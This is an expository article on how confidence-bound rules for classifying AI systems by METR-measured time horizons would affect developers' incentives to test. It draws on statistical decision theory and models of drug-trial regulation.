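# How confidence-bound classification rules change AI developers' incentives to test

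## Measured time horizons and three rules for classifying a system

A confidence-bound classification rule sorts products, sites or systems into legal classes by comparing a fixed limit with one end of a statistical interval rather than with the measured value. Such a rule is needed wherever a law depends on a quantity that nobody can measure exactly. For AI systems, that quantity could be the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a statistical model predicts that the system will succeed half the time. A law could place systems with short horizons in a lightly regulated class and those above some limit in a class that gives developers more duties. Such a limit is a proposal, not existing law.

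Suppose the limit is 8 hours. A test of a new system yields a point estimate (the single best figure for the horizon) of 4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.9 hours. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. Here the estimate is below the limit, but the top of the interval is above it. A statute that refers only to "a time horizon above 8 hours" doesn't specify which number to compare with the limit. The choice affects the developer's plans as well as the classification, because more testing tends to narrow the interval, which helps the developer under some rules and can hurt it under others.

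In December 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR added that it did not believe the upper end reflected the model's actual ability. Its tests had too few long tasks to rule out such a high figure.

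### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a score that a computer can turn into a pass or a fail. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person 3 seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer ones, which takes a person 8 hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

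METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The times depend heavily on who does the tasks. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons refer to someone with skill but little prior knowledge of the project, and a law would have to specify the same kind of person or measure horizons on a different scale.

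METR estimates how long a task would take a person if nobody has finished or attempted it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data from METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, puts the share of such tasks at 29%. Long tasks are more likely to lack human times. When METR released the suite in January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. An 8-hour limit would therefore fall where task lengths are based mostly on judgement.

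The AI system then attempts the same tasks. METR first spends some time on elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its full ability through tools, prompts and budget, using a small separate set of tasks. After that come the runs, a run being one attempt by the system at one task. Kwa and colleagues made about 8 per task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the group updates as it tests new systems, gives 6. To the passes and failures METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

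$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task and *p* is the predicted chance of success, while fitting the curve to the results sets *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The value of *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. With *h* at 4 hours and *β* at 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 1-hour task, 50% at 4 hours and 33% at 8. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, the step from 4 hours to 8 counts the same as the step from 8 to 16, and it is natural to express errors in the horizon as factors rather than hours.

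A horizon of 4 hours means that a system succeeds, on average, on about half of the tasks that take people 4 hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks sooner than people do. The system's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. When METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the system passed roughly a third of them every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. A system's score therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

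### What goes into the interval

METR calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, a resampling method. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. A computer draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, fits the curve to the resampled data, and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this procedure 10,000 times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Their spread gives the standard error, which is the typical distance that chance in the test creates between the point estimate and the true value.

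Most of the confidence interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) ranks as the most important source of uncertainty, often worth a factor of 2 in both directions. Kwa and colleagues point out that these errors are correlated across systems, since a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every system's horizon. The trend over time is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one system. But a legal limit depends on the figure for each system, and an unusually easy or hard suite could put a whole generation of systems on the wrong side of it.

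METR's confidence intervals leave out some errors. METR treats the human times as exact, although by its own analysis 80% of single human attempts fall only within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated times within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, included the uncertainty in human times when calculating the horizons, which widened the intervals by a modest 14%. A systematic error would be more serious. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

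Then there is the analyst's choice of method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Reasonable alternative curves give horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next model, that differ by a factor of about 1.5. METR also tried dropping the tasks whose text is public, about 15% of the suite, in case systems had seen them in training. For most systems this changed the horizon by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and so from one side of an 8-hour limit to the other. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks at which the model excels explains the drop.)

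A model's estimated horizon can fall even when its results are strictly better. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

All of this concerns only precision, meaning how narrow the interval is, and a precise estimate can still be far from the truth. A law with a horizon limit would have to specify the task suite, the human completion times and the curve before the choice of which end of the interval to use had a definite meaning.

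### How wide the published intervals have been

On METR's first task suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the point estimate. The enlarged suite of January 2026 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14, and the ratio fell to 2.3. The point estimate rose from 289 minutes to 320. GPT-5's estimate rose more, from 138 minutes to 214, but was still inside the old interval.

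The gain did not last, because the systems improved faster than the suite. A test can set an upper bound on a system's horizon only if the system fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Rein's colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which Becker recalled as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

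METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could do almost all of it. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

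On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which introduced a second suite, TH2, with much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that draws partly on The Information, Faisal (2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the new suite shares the old one's weakness on its longest tasks.

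If a working week is 40 hours, the best systems now have time horizons about five times as long as an 8-hour limit. The lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 was a little less than half its point estimate. In a similar interval around 40 hours, the lower bound would be a little less than 20 hours, still well above the limit. An 8-hour limit would therefore leave doubt mainly about smaller and older systems. At a limit high enough to separate the leading systems from one another, tasks are scarcest and there are very few human completion times.

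### The rules and the errors they allow

Clearing a system means classifying it below the limit, in the less regulated class. Under the upper-bound rule, the regulator clears a system only if the upper end of its confidence interval lies below the limit. Under the point-estimate rule, the regulator ignores the interval and clears a system if its point estimate lies below the limit. Under the lower-bound rule, the regulator clears a system unless the lower end of its interval lies above the limit.

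The system with an estimate of 4 hours and an interval from 1.8 to 8.9 hours fails the upper-bound rule and passes the other two. The table applies the same rules and 8-hour limit to four real systems. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra, and the rest come from METR's January 2026 release.

| System | Point estimate | Interval | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
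| OpenAI o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | clearance | clearance | clearance |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | stricter class | clearance | clearance |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | stricter class | clearance | clearance |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | stricter class | stricter class | clearance |

GPT-5 misses clearance under the upper-bound rule by one minute. It would have passed easily on METR's first suite, where the upper end of its interval was 4 hours 41 minutes. The system was the same both times, so its classification changed because the test did.

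Any of the rules can produce two kinds of error. A false clearance occurs when a system is cleared even though its true horizon is above the limit. A false restriction occurs when a system is placed in the stricter class even though its true horizon is below the limit. Nobody can observe the true horizon, so a regulator cannot identify individual errors, but the choice of rule determines how often each kind occurs.

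Suppose that the standard error is a factor of 1.5, as the interval from 1.8 to 8.9 hours implies, and that estimates follow a bell curve around the true horizon on a logarithmic scale. A system with a true horizon of 4 hours, half the limit, would then be wrongly placed in the stricter class about 60% of the time under the upper-bound rule, about 4% of the time under the point-estimate rule and almost never under the lower-bound rule. A system with a true horizon of 16 hours, twice the limit, would be wrongly cleared about 60% of the time under the lower-bound rule, about 4% of the time under the point-estimate rule and almost never under the upper-bound rule.

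Under the upper-bound rule, an unclear result leaves the system in the stricter class, so the developer bears the burden of uncertainty. The lower-bound rule shifts that burden to the public, because the regulator cannot restrict a system until even the low end of the range is above the limit. The point-estimate rule splits the burden about evenly, and a system exactly at the limit has roughly an even chance of clearance.

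A rule also needs to specify whether its confidence level is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. If the interval performs as designed, the upper-bound rule would clear a system with a true horizon exactly at the limit in 2.5% of tests. A one-sided 95% bound leaves the full 5% in the upper tail, so it is lower. For the system with an estimate of 4 hours, the one-sided bound is 7.8 hours and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 8.9 hours, so a rule that specified only "with 95% confidence" would leave that system's class undecided.

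## How each rule changes the chance of clearance as testing grows

Under all three rules, more testing raises the chance of clearance for a system below the limit and lowers it for a system above the limit. The rules differ in how much the chance changes, and so in how much a developer would pay to bring about or avoid that change.

### The chance of clearance under each rule

Let *d* be the number of doublings from a system's true horizon to the limit. With an 8-hour limit, *d* is 1 for a true horizon of 4 hours and −1 for a true horizon of 16 hours. Let *s* be the standard error of the test, also in doublings, and suppose again that errors follow a bell curve.

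A point estimate then misses the true horizon by some number of standard errors, *z*, which is positive when the estimate is too high. Under the point-estimate rule the regulator clears the system if the miss, *z* times *s*, is smaller than *d*, or in other words if *z* is smaller than *d/s*. The upper end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, so under the upper-bound rule *z* has to be smaller than *d/s* − 1.96. Under the lower-bound rule the 1.96 counts in the developer's favour. The chances of clearance are:

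$$P_{\text{point}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) \qquad P_{\text{upper}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s} - 1.96\right) \qquad P_{\text{lower}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s} + 1.96\right)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard errors from the centre. Half the curve lies to the left of the centre, so Φ(0) is 50%. Φ(1) is about 84%, Φ(1.96) is 97.5% and Φ(−1.96) is 2.5%.

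Testing changes *s* but not *d*. When *s* is so large that the estimate carries almost no information, *d/s* is close to zero and every system has about the same chance of clearance, whatever its true horizon. That chance is 50% under the point-estimate rule, 2.5% under the upper-bound rule and 97.5% under the lower-bound rule. As *s* shrinks towards zero, the chance approaches 100% for any system below the limit and zero for any system above it. A developer with a system below the limit can therefore gain up to 97.5 percentage points from more precise estimates under the upper-bound rule, but only 2.5 under the lower-bound rule. A developer with a system above the limit can lose up to 2.5 points under the upper-bound rule and 97.5 under the lower-bound rule.

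Measurement scientists use the same rules to decide whether products meet their specifications. JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, calls the point-estimate rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", the upper-bound rule "guarded acceptance" and the lower-bound rule "guarded rejection". The committee points out that, for a given quality of measurement, a rule that reduces one kind of error always increases the other. Better measurement can reduce both, so it matters whether a rule gives anyone a reason to pay for it.

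### A worked example with an 8-hour limit

METR's January 2026 results give a realistic value for *s*. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the point estimate, or 1.2 doublings above it. Dividing 1.2 by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.61 doublings, a factor of about 1.5. If a developer can pay for more suites of fresh, independent tasks of the same kind, the standard error falls with the square root of the number of suites, so halving it takes four suites.

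The table shows the chance of clearance for two systems, one with a true horizon of 4 hours (one doubling below the limit) and one with a true horizon of 11.3 hours (half a doubling above it).

| Suites | *s* | 4 h: upper-bound | 4 h: point-estimate | 4 h: lower-bound | 11.3 h: upper-bound | 11.3 h: point-estimate | 11.3 h: lower-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1.22 | 13% | 79% | over 99% | 0.9% | 34% | 94% |
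| 1 | 0.61 | 37% | 95% | over 99% | 0.3% | 21% | 87% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 64% | 99% | over 99% | 0.1% | 12% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 81% | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.1% | 8% | 71% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

Under the upper-bound rule, a developer with a 4-hour system raises its chance of clearance from 37% to 91% by running four suites instead of one. Under the point-estimate rule, its chance is already 95% after one suite, so running more suites can raise it only slightly.

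The percentages are sensitive to *s*. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put its historical error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, which corresponds to an *s* of 0.51. With that value, the 4-hour system would have a 50% chance of clearance under the upper-bound rule with one suite, up from 37%. A one-sided 95% bound would have about the same effect, because it replaces 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula.

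Using a single value of *s* is also a simplification because METR's intervals are lopsided. For Opus 4.5, the lower side of the interval implies a standard error of 0.47 and the upper side implies 0.61. The upper-side figure also varies between systems, from 0.37 for o3 to 1.25 for the much more capable Opus 4.6. The values will differ again on the newer suite from Kinniment and colleagues.

METR's enlargement of its suite in January is a partial check on how well the square-root rule describes real suites. The suite grew by 34%, which should have cut standard errors by about 14%. For Opus 4.5, the upper side of the interval fell by 44%, from 1.09 to 0.61. For GPT-5, the interval did not improve, and its top was 4.1 times its bottom both before and after. This is probably because most of the added information was about long tasks. As the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark),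 METR* points out, the width of the interval depends mainly on tasks near the system's horizon, the length at which it succeeds about half the time. A "suite's worth" of extra testing therefore has to mean extra tasks near that length.

The extra tasks also have to be of the same kind as the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, so adding tasks from a different distribution changes the quantity being estimated. METR thinks this probably happened to a small extent in January, when the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Extra runs on the old tasks are no substitute, because they don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

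A more serious limit on the formulas is that they assume estimates are centred on the true horizon. METR estimates that the choice of curve alone can lower a recent model's measured horizon by up to 35%, and adding tasks doesn't average out this error. Suppose a system's true horizon is 10 hours and the legally prescribed curve gives estimates around 6.5. Under the upper-bound rule, the chance of false clearance would be 7% with one suite, 16% with four and 50% with sixteen, because more testing would narrow the interval around the wrong value. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3, which is about twice as large as the curve error when both are measured in doublings.

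### Who gains from a vague test

Under the point-estimate rule, a smaller, less precise test raises the chance of clearance for developers over the limit and lowers it for those below. The developer of the 11.3-hour system has a 21% chance of clearance with one suite, 34% with a quarter of a suite, and 5% with four suites. If the law lets developers choose the size of the test, those over the limit will choose the smallest. If equal numbers of developers have 4-hour and 11.3-hour systems and each runs one suite, about 18% of the systems that the regulator clears will be over the limit. That share rises to 26% if the developers of the 11.3-hour systems cut their tests to a quarter of a suite. Under the upper-bound rule, the same cut raises the share from just under 1% to about 2%.

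The lower-bound rule gives every developer whose system is over the limit a much stronger reason to keep the interval wide. The 11.3-hour system has an 87% chance of clearance with one suite, and lowering that to 50% would take nearly six. A system exactly at the limit has a 97.5% chance however much it is tested, and a system below the limit has a still higher chance. More testing can therefore do almost nothing to improve the chance of clearance for systems below the limit and can greatly reduce it for those above, so under this rule any precision will have to come from the regulator.

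The lower-bound rule can work well for speeding fines because the police choose the radar. In an example from JCGM, police have a radar with a standard error of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h before they issue a ticket, so they should ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more. With a standard error of 10%, the same formula gives a threshold of about 145 km/h, so drivers would prefer the less precise radar. Under a horizon law, the developer is in the driver's position but may also choose how precise the measurement is.

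Under the upper-bound rule, a vague test can add at most 2.5 percentage points to any developer's chance of clearance. That ceiling applies to a single test with a properly calculated interval, and a developer that could discard a bad result and try again would have a higher chance. Even a 2.5% chance may be worth buying if testing is cheap enough. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether a significance threshold for drug trials is strict enough depends on the cost of a trial as a share of the revenue from approval. Similarly, if clearance were worth more than 40 times the cost of the smallest permitted test, developers far over the limit would profit on average from paying for a 2.5% chance of false clearance.

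### What precision costs and what it is worth

So far the developer has cared only about its chance of clearance. If testing costs money, the developer will choose the number of suites, *n*, that makes its expected net gain as large as possible:

$$\text{net gain} = V \times P(n) - C(n)$$

Here *V* is the value of clearance, such as the cost of the duties the developer avoids, *P(n)* is the chance of clearance with *n* suites, and *C(n)* is the cost of testing. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses the same form for a company seeking drug approval, with a fixed cost to enter the process and a further cost per trial patient.

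Suppose that clearance is worth ten times the cost of a suite, that a developer can buy only whole suites, and that an untested system goes into the stricter class. Suppose also that the developer knows its system's true horizon, although in practice it could only estimate it. Under the upper-bound rule, its best choices would be as follows.

| True horizon | Best number of suites | Chance of clearance | Net gain, in suites |
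|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 1 | 91% | 8.1 |
| 3 h | 2 | 91% | 7.1 |
| 4 h | 3 | 81% | 5.1 |
| 5 h | 4 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 5.5 h | 1 | 14% | 0.4 |
| 7 h | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A developer whose system has a true horizon far below the limit needs only one suite. The number of suites developers buy rises as the true horizon approaches the limit, reaches four at 5 hours, and then drops sharply. The developer of the 5.5-hour system still buys one suite, but only as a gamble on a lucky result. Somewhere above 6 hours, even that gamble is no longer worthwhile.

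The collapse happens because the amount of testing needed rises with the inverse square of the distance to the limit. For an 80% chance of clearance, a 4-hour system needs about 3 suites, a 6-hour system 17 and a 7-hour system 79. All three legally qualify for the less regulated class, but proving it for the 7-hour system would cost nearly eight times what clearance is worth. Hossain and colleagues prove a similar result for their drug company. Under any significance threshold, companies don't apply if their drug is below a certain level of effectiveness, and if the threshold is strict enough, some of the drugs they hold back are better than those already on the market.

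A higher value of clearance moves the point of collapse closer to the limit. If clearance were worth 20 suites, the developer of a 6-hour system would run seven, for a 44% chance, and the developer of a 7-hour system would roughly break even on one. The amount of testing a developer chooses also implies how much it values clearance. *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* (2020) shows that choosing a target for a trial's expected chance of success amounts to choosing a value for the success. In the example here, a developer that stops at three suites for a 4-hour system is acting as if clearance were worth between six and ten suites. A regulator could use such choices to learn something about how burdensome developers find the stricter class.

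Under the point-estimate rule with the same costs, no developer would buy a second suite. It would raise the chance of clearance by at most 8 percentage points, which is worth less than the suite costs. That maximum occurs for a system with a true horizon of about 5.6 hours. Under the upper-bound rule, the second suite adds 27 points for the 4-hour system. Under the lower-bound rule, developers have no reason to run more than the smallest test the law accepts.

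METR makes roughly 1,000 runs to test one system, which takes at least one to two weeks because runs fail and people have to check suspicious results. Creating new tasks is likely to cost far more. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At that rate, timing people on another 31 eight-hour tasks would take almost 1,000 hours of skilled work, and 31 forty-hour tasks would take almost 5,000. Scoring may also become more expensive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included more open-ended tasks, including one in which AI systems designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the results. As the limit rises, each unit of precision will probably cost more, and the collapse will begin further below the limit unless clearance also becomes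 more valuable.

A developer that finds precision too expensive can accept the stricter class, or it can build or release a weaker system. In the example, a 6-hour system brings almost no net gain, while a 4-hour system brings a gain worth about five suites. The developer would therefore benefit from cutting the horizon from 6 hours to 4 if it valued the lost ability at less than that. But a 6-hour system is already below the legislature's limit, and the weaker system provides no better evidence about systems near that limit. Some regulators might still welcome the result, since the law is meant to discourage long horizons. Under the point-estimate rule, the developer would have much less reason to weaken its system, because a 6-hour system has a 75% chance of clearance after one suite.

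The collapse depends on clearance being all or nothing. *Competing Incentives in Sequential Sampling Rules* (Singham and Shanthikumar, 2021) studies a regulator that pays a company in proportion to the lower confidence bound on its performance, for example on its cuts in emissions. This scheme has no limit to pass, and each extra sample raises the expected payment a little. The best number of samples depends on how much the results vary and what each sample costs. A law whose duties grew gradually with the upper confidence bound on a system's horizon might keep some incentive to test at every horizon, although it would be harder to write and enforce.

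### Is the upper-bound rule just a lower limit?

With one suite, the upper end of the interval is 2.3 times the point estimate, so under the upper-bound rule with an 8-hour limit, the regulator clears a system only if its estimate is below about 3.5 hours. A sceptic could say that the limit is therefore really 3.5 hours, and that a legislature wanting that much caution could write 3.5 hours into the law and use the point-estimate rule, which doesn't require a confidence interval.

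The two laws give the same results with exactly one suite, but their results differ when the amount of testing changes. Under the upper-bound rule, the highest estimate that earns clearance rises with precision, from 3.5 hours with one suite to 5.3 with four and 6.5 with sixteen, while a fixed limit stays at 3.5 hours. The 4-hour system has a 37% chance of clearance under either law with one suite. Four suites raise this to 91% under the upper-bound rule but lower it to 26% under the fixed limit, because the system's true horizon is above 3.5 hours. Under the fixed limit, its developer would have a reason to avoid precision even though the system is well below the 8 hours that the legislature cared about. The developer of a 3-hour system would still gain from more testing under the fixed limit, but four suites would raise its chance only from 64% to 76%, compared with more than 99% under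 the upper-bound rule.

The fixed limit also protects the public less when tests are small. A system with a true horizon of exactly 8 hours, tested on a quarter of a suite, would have a 16% chance of clearance under a fixed limit of 3.5 hours. The chance would stay at 2.5% under the upper-bound rule.

A minimum standard of precision would fix that second problem. Regulators of measuring instruments have used such a standard. In an example from JCGM, an instrument passes if its measured error is within the permitted maximum and twice the standard error of that measurement is no more than a third of the maximum. An appendix to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British body that accredits laboratories, explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. A horizon law could combine a 3.5-hour limit on the point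 estimate with a maximum standard error of 0.61 doublings. A system with a horizon of 8 hours or more would then have at most a 2.5% chance of clearance. Developers would know in advance how much testing they had to pay for, and the law would be easier to explain than one based on intervals.

This may well be the better law for a regulator satisfied with the precision of one suite. But it gives the developer of the 4-hour system no reason to test beyond the minimum, and its figures would go out of date as tests changed. The equivalent fixed limit would have been 1.8 hours instead of 3.5 with the wider interval that Opus 4.5 had on METR's first suite. The legislature would have to revise the limit whenever tests changed, whereas the upper-bound rule adjusts automatically.

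## Formal models of firms that choose whether and how much to test

Economists and statisticians have modelled companies that pay for the evidence they submit to a regulator, mostly with drug trials in mind. These companies usually want to show a high value, such as a drug's effectiveness, so the cautious estimate is the lower bound of the confidence interval. A developer under a horizon law wants to show a low value, so the cautious estimate is the upper bound. The models describe an upper-bound rule if their direction is reversed.

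### Paying for a better confidence bound

In the model of Singham and Shanthikumar, a regulator pays a company one unit of money for each unit of its lower confidence bound, and the company pays *c* for each sample. Samples vary around the true mean *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, so the standard error after *n* samples is *σ/√n*. The company's expected profit is

$$\mu - \frac{z\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} - cn$$

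where *z* is 1.645 for a 90% interval. The company cannot change *μ*, so it wants the other two terms to be as small as possible. One more sample costs *c* and raises the expected bound by about *zσ/(2n*<sup>3/2</sup>*)*. The company should buy samples until the two are equal, which gives

$$n^* = \left(\frac{z\sigma}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

With *σ* at 0.5, *c* at 0.001 and 90% confidence, the fraction is about 411 and *n\** is about 55. The company spends 0.055 on samples and loses 0.111 of its payment to the width of the interval. At the optimum, this loss is always twice the spending on samples, so even a company with a strong incentive to test stops while considerable uncertainty remains. Noisier results make it buy more samples, but too few to restore the lost precision. Doubling *σ* raises *n\** by 59%, and the standard error also rises by 59%.

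The true mean *μ* doesn't appear in the formula for *n\**, so good and bad performers buy the same amount of evidence, unlike developers under an all-or-nothing classification. If the gradual law suggested earlier made each doubling of the upper end of a developer's 95% interval cost as much as ten suites, and one suite gave a standard error of 0.61 doublings, *n\** would be 3.3. Every developer would buy about three suites, including the developer of the 7-hour system, who bought none under the all-or-nothing rule.

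Singham and Shanthikumar's second result concerns a company that knows *σ* when the regulator does not, perhaps from its own earlier tests. The regulator has to estimate *σ* from the submitted data, and a small sample sometimes gives an estimate that is too low. The company can exploit this by sampling one item at a time, even though it must submit every result. It stops as soon as the loss from the interval's width plus the money spent is no greater than it would expect at *n\**. Otherwise it stops at *n\**, so the strategy never leaves it worse off. In simulations with the same *σ* and *c*, the company bought about 30% fewer samples on average, which left the regulator with less evidence, but reduced its combined loss and spending by only about 2%.

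The remedy they propose is a higher confidence level, which raises *z* and therefore *n\**, and reduces the scope for a lucky stop. In their simulations, raising the level from 90% to 99.9999% cut the shortfall in samples from 30% to 7%. Their proof covers only the case in which the company doesn't know *σ* either. Under a classification rule, the developer of a 4-hour system would need about twelve suites at 99.9999%, instead of three, for an 80% chance of clearance. Making developers fix the size of the test in advance would require less testing.

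### Test cost, profit and the error a regulator can tolerate

Drug approval is a yes-or-no decision, so it resembles clearance more closely than a graduated payment does. Regulators usually test the hypothesis that a drug doesn't work, and they accept a small, conventional chance, such as 5%, of approving a drug that is ineffective. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives that chance from the money at stake instead of from convention.

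A company knows whether its product is good. It can pay *c* for a trial, and approval brings it a profit of *b* before the cost of the trial. The regulator announces its test in advance, and the test approves a bad product with a probability of at most *α*. A company with a bad product can therefore expect at most

$$\alpha b - c$$

from a trial. This is a loss whenever *α* is below *c/b*. With an error rate below the cost of the test divided by the profit from approval, no company pays to test a product that it knows to be bad. Repeated attempts don't rescue the gamble, because each new trial costs *c* again.

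Tetenov (2017) explains in a set of lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, why a cautious regulator should choose this level. A regulator that doesn't know how many bad products companies could propose must assume that the supply is endless. If companies applied regardless of their chances, its only safe policy would be to approve nothing. Because companies consider their chances before applying, it can set *α* at *c/b* and approve the good products that pass. A stricter test would deter no more bad products and would fail more good ones. A regulator that knew something about the mix of good and bad products would choose a slightly looser test, accepting a few products just below the standard to give all the good ones a better chance of passing.

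For an average drug, Tetenov divides $119.2 million in final-stage trial costs by $802 million in profit and gets a tolerated error rate of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the rate to 2.7%. If approval depended on a single trial, a uniform 5% rate would be stricter than necessary for the average drug and too lax for the best-selling drugs.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a larger market can make it profitable to test ineffective drugs. In its example, a $10 million trial approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the owner of an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the owner gains $40 million on average from the same trial. If 20 ineffective drugs were then tested for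 every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

A company may also be unsure whether its product is good. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* extends the argument to this case. A company that wants to make money applies only if it puts its chance of approval at *c/b* or more. At most *α* of that chance can come from the possibility that the product is bad and passes by luck. Among approved products, the share of bad ones is therefore at most

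$$\frac{\alpha}{c/b} = \frac{\alpha b}{c}$$

To keep that share below 25%, a regulator would set *α* at a quarter of *c/b*. The bound holds for expected numbers of approvals even if the companies' beliefs are wrong, as long as companies as a group don't expect to lose money on their trials.

If an AI evaluation costs $1 million and the market is worth $1 billion, the tolerated error rate is below 0.1%. The upper-bound rule gives a system exactly at the limit a 2.5% chance of clearance, which is 25 times too high. The system's developer would pay $1 million for a gamble worth $25 million on average.

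The chance of a false clearance falls as the true horizon rises, so the gamble is profitable only up to a certain horizon. Under the 8-hour limit, that horizon is about 13 hours if one suite costs $1 million. If the law also accepted a quarter of a suite for $250,000, it would be about 29 hours, because the smaller test is both cheaper and less precise. Lawmakers could respond by setting a minimum test size or by requiring a higher confidence level for cheaper tests. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% with a full suite would require the upper end of the confidence interval to lie 3.09 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.96. The developer of the 4-hour system would then need about six suites instead of three for an 80% chance of clearance.

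### What clearance is worth to an AI developer

The $1 billion figure is right only if a developer needs clearance to enter the market at all. Under the horizon law considered here, a developer that refuses the test can still sell its system under the stricter class. The profit from clearance, *b*, is then the cost of the extra duties it avoids plus any income it would have lost through delay. If *b* is $20 million, the tolerated error rate is 5%, so an ordinary 95% interval is strict enough. But *b* approaches the value of the whole market if the duties amount to a ban, or if a delay of some months would let competitors overtake the developer. A legislature that made the duties heavier would therefore also have to make clearance harder to obtain by luck.

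The argument depends on untested systems being in the stricter class by default. If a lower-bound rule left them in the less regulated class, developers would get the full benefit of that class without testing and would have no legal reason to test.

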